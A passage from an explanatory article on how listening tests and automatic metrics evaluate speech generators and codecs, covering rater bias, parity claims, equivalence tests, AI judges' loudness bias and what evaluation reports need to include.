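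Men and women may also use the scale differently. In *MOS-Bias*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings by native Japanese speakers from the large test of 187 systems. Men's ratings averaged 2.99 and women's 2.89. The gap was 0.17 points for the worst speech (a MOS between 1 and 2) and shrank steadily to 0.03 for the best (between 4 and 5), perhaps because scores near the top have less room to differ.

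The study's tiny p-value overstates the evidence for the overall gap, because the significance test treats some 39,000 ratings as independent when they came from a few hundred people, who gave more than a hundred each on average. If the listeners' personal averages had a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin of error on the difference between men and women would be about ±0.11, as large as the gap itself. *ParsVoice* found a gap in the same direction, with average ratings of 3.76 from men and 3.46 from women, but it had only 11 volunteers in each group.

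Even if the gap between men's and women's ratings is real, it would rarely change a conclusion. Raising the share of men on a panel from 40% to 60% would bring a very poor system's score about 0.03 points closer to an excellent one's, whereas moving the test from American to British raters shifted some scores by a full point. A laboratory should therefore keep the country and platform the same before it worries about the balance of men and women, although that balance is easy to report.

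### Scores, gaps and ranks

Raw scores are comparable between tests only under narrow conditions. In the Google study, MOS changed by an average of just 0.015 points between the original tests and reruns done within about a year with the same clips, question, scale and platform. Each test also contained a single system, so there were no other systems whose replacement could affect its score. These results are a useful exception to the rule, repeated by Cooper and colleagues, against comparing scores from separate tests.

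System rankings across a wide range of quality hold up even when the listeners and the systems being compared change. *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) tested 187 systems, including entries from contests held between 2008 and 2020, partly to see whether old results hold. Most of the contest entries were in English, the new listeners were Japanese, and every system was rated alongside a different set of systems than before. Within each contest, the new system averages correlated with the old ones at 0.91 or higher. Scores typically moved by as much as 0.77 points in one contest and 0.23 in another. Averages for single clips matched much less closely, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.87, so a crowd's rating of one clip is less reliable than its rating of a system.

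The score gap between two systems on the same page, or between a system and a fixed comparison clip, repeats better than a raw score but less well than a ranking. Daily shifts in how generously the panel scores cancel out, but a panel that bunches its scores will still shrink the gap. Rankings become unreliable when the gap is within the margin of error, because a second test is then as likely to reverse the order as to confirm it.

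Lechler and colleagues similarly recommend crowdsourced MUSHRA for tracking a model during development and comparing it with rivals, where the ranking of the models matters most. Official certification may still need expert listeners, because its scores must be comparable across laboratories. Prolific listeners' absolute scores closely matched the experts', but this is a single result on four codecs and would need checking against a trained panel before being applied to generated speech or music.

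## What a score shows about a model

Most people see only one number from a listening test, cited in a paper or company announcement to support a claim about a model. Four kinds of claim are common, and each needs different evidence.

### "Our MOS is higher than theirs"

A MOS depends partly on the other clips in the same listening test. If a developer reports a MOS of 4.2 and cites a rival's published 4.0, the difference may come from the tests rather than the models. King writes that a MOS compared with one from a different listening test "is misleading and should be ignored".

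A model's score also depends on the material being rated. Minixhofer and colleagues ran their test on four kinds of speech, with 50 raters for each, and kept the scale, the recruitment website and nearly all of the instructions the same.

| Kind of speech | MOS of human recordings | MOS of E2-TTS |
|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 3.72 | 3.44 |
| Noisy audiobooks | 3.35 | 3.00 |
| YouTube videos | 3.75 | 3.40 |
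| Children talking | 3.96 | 3.82 |

The same E2-TTS generator scored 0.82 points higher on children's speech than on noisy audiobooks. Its score on children's speech was well above the score of real people reading noisy audiobooks, but this doesn't mean it sounds more natural than a person. Subtracting the human recordings' score helps, since the gap between the two scores varies only from 0.14 to 0.35. But the gap still depends on how good the recordings are and how much of the scale the raters use.

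Automatic scores have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues found that studies that claim to use the same standard recordings, LibriSpeech test-clean, use very different parts of them. VALL-E's developers tested 1,234 utterances, F5-TTS's developers 1,127 and MaskGCT's only 40. The studies also measure voice similarity differently. VALL-E's developers left the sample recording out of the generated clip before comparing the two. *VALL-E 2* (2024), the paper on its successor, left it in, which should raise the score because the clip then contains part of the recording it is compared with.

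A claim that one model beats another needs both models in one test, and any copy of the rival has to be faithful. King points out that researchers often can't rebuild a published system, because the description is incomplete or the code and data are private. Minixhofer and colleagues had to use another group's version of NaturalSpeech 2. It scored 2.05, second from last, although the original developers had reported that their system matched human recordings. The score doesn't show whether the copy was poor or the original claim was wrong.

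Contests avoid part of the problem because each team runs its own system and the organisers test them all together. The Blizzard Challenge has also included benchmark systems since 2008 to make results easier to compare from year to year.

### "Indistinguishable from human speech"

A claim that a generator matches the quality of human recordings usually means that a test found no statistically significant difference between them. That can happen because the two are equally good or because the test was too small to detect a difference.

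Suppose the invented test of four speech generators, in which the difference between two systems had a standard error of 1.57 points, puts the human recordings 2 points ahead of the best generator on MUSHRA's 100-point scale. The 95% interval for the gap is

$$2 \pm 1.96 \times 1.57 = -1.1 \text{ to } 5.1$$

The confidence interval for the difference between the recordings and the model's output includes zero, so the difference is not significant. The interval also includes 5, so the recordings could be 5 points better, which is more than the gap between many rival systems.

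An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the developer. The laboratory first decides how large a gap would be too small to matter, say 3 points either way. It then has to reject two possibilities, each at the 5% level: that the recordings are at least 3 points better, and that the generator is at least 3 points better. This amounts to checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and 3. Here it is

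$$2 \pm 1.645 \times 1.57 = -0.6 \text{ to } 4.6$$

so the test fails. With this standard error, the generator could pass only if the observed gap were about 0.4 points or less, and that would happen only about one time in five even if the two were exactly equal. For an 80% chance of passing, the standard error has to fall to about 1.02. Under the same assumptions as before, that takes roughly 175 raters and 94 sentences instead of 75 and 40.

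A developer who relies on a non-significant result has an incentive to run a smaller, noisier test, because that makes parity easier to claim. The margin for parity also has to be fixed before the results are in, since almost any gap can pass if the laboratory picks the margin afterwards.

*NaturalSpeech* (2022) concluded that its speech generator had reached "human-level quality" because listeners' ratings of the generator and of human recordings did not differ significantly. Twenty judges rated each of 50 sentences. The generator's MOS was 4.56 and the human recordings' was 4.58 (p = 0.71). In direct comparisons, the CMOS was −0.01 (p = 0.69).

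The data are stronger than that reasoning. If the comparison ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, the simple formula gives a margin of ±0.06 for 1,000 ratings. Google's repeated comparison tests suggest widening it by a factor of 1.67, to about ±0.10. The true CMOS was therefore probably no lower than about −0.11, the score that would result if one judge in nine found the recording slightly better and the rest heard no difference. Most people would accept that as equivalent. However, the result covers only isolated sentences in one speaker's voice, and the recordings scored 4.58 out of 5, so the MOS half of the test had little room to show a difference.

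Later papers claimed parity for systems that imitate a voice from a short sample. In March 2024, *NaturalSpeech 3* claimed to be the first to reach human level in this task, and *VALL-E 2* made the same claim three months later. *NaturalSpeech 3* bases its claim partly on two results that favour opposite sides. Its CMOS of −0.08 slightly favours the recordings, while UTMOS, a program that predicts MOS, scores the system's speech 0.16 higher than the recordings. King rejects the VALL-E 2 claim because it rests on MOS values that other researchers had reported from many different tests.

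Minixhofer and colleagues' shared test included seven generators whose developers had reported scores level with or above those of human recordings. All seven scored below the recordings on both MOS and CMOS, with CMOS averages from −0.17 for MaskGCT to −1.42 for NaturalSpeech 2. The only generator that matched the recordings on CMOS was Vevo, whose developers had reported that it fell short of human speech. For three of the seven, the test used a modified version or one made by another group, which may have lowered their scores.

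The original claims may also have been right about the speech their developers tested. E2-TTS scored about the same as the recordings on clean audiobooks (−0.02) but clearly lower on children's speech (−0.42).

Whether a system scores as well as recordings of human speech can also depend on the listeners. In the 2019 Blizzard Challenge, speech experts rated one system as natural as the recordings, but other groups of listeners did not.

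Some papers report that their system scores higher than the recordings. King thinks the usual cause is carelessness with the recordings. A sentence cut from the middle of a longer reading can sound odd on its own, and listeners give a noisy recording a lower score than a clean generated clip.

Even a proper equivalence test on naturalness would not show that a voice is indistinguishable from a person's. Two clips can earn the same rating even when listeners know which one is synthetic, just as callers can prefer a voice that sounds less human. Showing that a voice is indistinguishable requires a test in which raters try to pick out the human. Yang and colleagues recommend this "audio Turing test", partly because it does not saturate the way MOS does. The laboratory should also include a slightly worse system and show that the same raters detect it, because otherwise their failure to detect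 the best system means little.

### "The best model"

A listening test shows which model does best on one question and one kind of material, usually short sentences played on their own. Clark, Silen and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech*, tested whether such results carry over to longer speech. Raters judged the same material as isolated sentences, as whole paragraphs, and as speech that followed text or audio given as context. The three sets of results differed and did not necessarily correlate, both for one speaker reading paragraphs and for a dialogue between two speakers.

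A developer choosing a voice for audiobooks can't assume that the voice that scores best on single sentences will also score best on chapters. In 2026, Yang and colleagues found that suitable test sets and measures for long speech were still lacking.

Results on short sentences also vary with the kind of speech. In Minixhofer and colleagues' direct comparisons, TorToiSe was the best of the 20 generators on clean audiobooks, where raters preferred it to the human recordings (+0.30), but it came fourth from last on YouTube speech (−1.44).

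Which system is best can depend on what the test measures. King recounts that in the Blizzard Challenge, statistical models produced the most intelligible speech for nearly a decade, while systems that joined fragments of recordings produced the most natural speech. A company that needed railway announcements and one that needed a pleasant storyteller could reasonably have bought different systems based on the same results.

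An average can also hide rare but serious faults. Suppose a speech generator gets a word wrong in one sentence out of 50, and raters give those clips 1 and all the others 4.5. Its MOS is 4.43, higher than the 4.4 of a rival that never makes a mistake. The rival would be the better choice for reading out medicine doses. In practice the errors usually lower the score even less, because raters who can't see the text may not notice a fluent wrong word.

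A test may also miss a fault because none of its sentences trigger it. If a fault affects 2% of sentences, there is a 45% chance that it won't appear in a 40-sentence test. Finding no faults in 40 clips rules out only fault rates above about 7%, at 95% confidence, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 fault-free clips. Listeners don't have to rate all of those clips. A developer can run speech recognition on several hundred, have people check the suspicious ones, and report the number of failures beside the average score. Minixhofer and colleagues do something similar on their benchmark website, where they list how many of each system's clips had high word error rates.

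Recognition misses some faults, such as a formula read with the wrong grouping, so the test sentences need to include what tends to go wrong. According to King, many research systems now make errors with abbreviations and symbols that older systems would never have made. But hard sentences are useful only if someone might want to hear them. King criticises one published set of 100 for its artificial word combinations and prefers another, written by hand to cover questions, foreign words, compound nouns and punctuation.

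Overlap with the training data can inflate a score. The speech generator Spark-TTS was trained partly on VCTK, a collection of recordings widely used to test voice imitation, so a good score on VCTK voices is weak evidence of how well it imitates voices it wasn't trained on.

The listeners should also suit the intended use. Cooper and colleagues say, for example, that language learners should help to evaluate a voice made for them. If a paper tests no particular use, they want it to analyse why the new system did better, so that readers at least learn where the advantage might carry over.

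### "Our automatic score agrees with listeners"

Many developers report a score computed by a program instead of, or alongside, the results of a listening test. When the program predicts MOS, Cooper and colleagues ask authors to call the output "predicted MOS", because it isn't an average of listeners' ratings.

A program trained on listeners' ratings can at best reproduce them, including the panel's errors. UTMOS was trained on ratings of clips from about a decade of speech contests. Minixhofer and colleagues compared its ranking of their 20 generators with the listeners' MOS ranking. The correlation was 0.51 on clean audiobooks and 0.47 on noisy ones, but −0.12 on YouTube speech and −0.02 on children's speech, where the program was no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues add that such programs usually give a single number with no margin of error, so a small gain in predicted MOS may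 not be a real improvement.

Older measures compare a processed clip with the original instead of learning from ratings of generators. Lechler and colleagues checked six measures against their crowdsourced MUSHRA scores for 40 recordings, each processed by three traditional and three neural codecs. The table shows the correlations, with the sign reversed for SCOREQ because a lower SCOREQ means better quality.

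| Measure | Neural codecs | Traditional codecs | All six codecs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOREQ | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| POLQA | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| PESQ | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| ViSQOL | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| DNSMOS-SIG | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| NISQA | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

PESQ, POLQA and ViSQOL, which compare signals, also gave neural codecs lower scores than listeners' opinions justified. A neural codec rebuilds speech and may change details that nobody hears, but these measures count the changes as damage. A developer who used PESQ to choose between a neural and a traditional codec could therefore pick the one that listeners like less.

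SCOREQ, a neural network that also uses a reference, did equally well on both kinds. That is encouraging, but the result comes from six codecs of widely different quality, and a correlation of 0.80 across that range doesn't mean that SCOREQ can rank two good codecs.

For generated speech, which has no single correct original, Minixhofer and colleagues propose a measure called TTSDS2 that compares collections of clips. For a feature such as pitch, it measures how far the distribution in the generated speech lies from the distribution in real speech ($W_{\text{real}}$) and from the nearest of several kinds of noise ($W_{\text{noise}}$). The score is

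$$100 \times \frac{W_{\text{noise}}}{W_{\text{real}} + W_{\text{noise}}}$$

averaged over several features. It approaches 100 when the speech resembles real speech and is 50 when it lies equally far from both. Its correlation with listeners' rankings averaged 0.67 and never fell below 0.50 on any kind of speech, which none of the rival measures managed. Still, the researchers say it can't replace listeners, and it doesn't notice when a system departs from its text.

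*Evaluating Generative Audio Systems and Their Metrics* (Vinay and Lerch, 2022) compared eight measures with a MUSHRA-style listening study of three generators of single musical notes, and concluded that the measures did not adequately describe perceived quality. One measure scored the anchor, filtered at 1 kHz and reduced to 8 bits, better than any of the generators.

#### AI judges

The newest substitutes for human listeners are AI models that pick the better of two clips and often explain the choice. Some are general-purpose models, and others have had extra training on speech quality, in some cases on human preferences. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) audited six automatic judges, five of which can compare pairs, by changing one property of a clip at a time. They also had 15 people judge a sample of the pairs. In the table, 50% means no preference, and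 a tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

| Changed clip | Chosen by the AI judges | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Same clip, 6 decibels louder | 58% | 61% |
| Same meaning in a richer sentence | 71% | 55% |
| Happy delivery instead of neutral | 53% | 41% |
| Sad delivery instead of neutral | 40% | 22% |

Adding silence or repeating the speech did not make a short sentence win, so clip length alone does not explain the judges' preference for richer sentences. The judges do differ from listeners, whose slight preference could be chance. The human figures come from only 60 pairs in all, so the smaller gaps between judges and people are uncertain.

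All five automated judges preferred the louder clip, and human listeners did so at least as strongly. Agreement with listeners is therefore not enough to make a judge valid. Even if a judge matched this panel perfectly, a developer could still raise a model's score by turning up the volume. Evaluators can remove this bias by equalising loudness before people or programs judge the clips. The preference may not come from training on listeners' ratings, since the two general-purpose models, both versions of Google's Gemini, had it without extra training as speech judges.

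The judges' explanations would not have exposed the problem. They mostly used words such as "naturalness" and "prosody", whatever the researchers had changed, and those from one judge, UniSRM, never mentioned loudness. Huo and colleagues warn that training a generator to score higher with such a judge could make its speech louder but no better.

Showing that an automatic score agrees with listeners requires a listening test on the same kind of speech, with systems as close in quality as the ones the developer wants to rank. The scoring program must not have trained on ratings of the systems in that test.

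### What a report has to include

Readers can check few of these claims because papers leave out so much. *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* examined 80 papers from Interspeech 2022, a major speech conference. Many said too little about how they recruited, filtered, instructed and paid raters, or about where the raters lived and which languages they spoke. When the study varied such details in its own tests, three speech generators ranked in at least three of the six possible orders.

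Cooper and colleagues want every paper to report the question, the scale, the number of listeners, the number of clips per system, the number of ratings per clip, and the statistical test. The table adds details that readers need to judge the four claims.

| Detail | What the reader can judge with it |
|---|---|
| The exact question, labels, steps and instructions | Whether "natural" meant clean sound, a human voice or something else |
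| Numbers of raters, sentences, clips and ratings | Whether the result extends to other people and other text |
| Platform, country, first language, pay and listening equipment | Whose opinion the score represents |
| Screening rules, with the number of raters removed at each stage | Whether the researchers removed careless raters or dissenting ones |
| Every system in the test, with its version and source | Whether the rivals were fair copies, and what set the range of quality |
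| Scores of the human recordings and any anchors | How much room the scale left at the top |
| How the researchers chose sentences, voices and seeds, and whether they filtered clips | Whether the clips are typical of the model |
| Volume settings, and whether raters saw the text | Whether loudness or unnoticed wrong words affected the scores |
| Intervals for the differences, and what they allow for | Whether a lead could be chance |
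| For a claim of parity, the margin and when the researchers set it | Whether "no difference" means equality or a small test |
| For an automatic score, the program, its version and its record on similar speech | Whether a gain in the score means anything to a listener |

Publishing individual ratings lets readers check a study's analysis. Minixhofer and colleagues released 11,282 of their 11,846 ratings, withholding those tied to human recordings for licensing reasons. Readers can group the released ratings by rater or by kind of speech and see whether the generators still rank in the same order.
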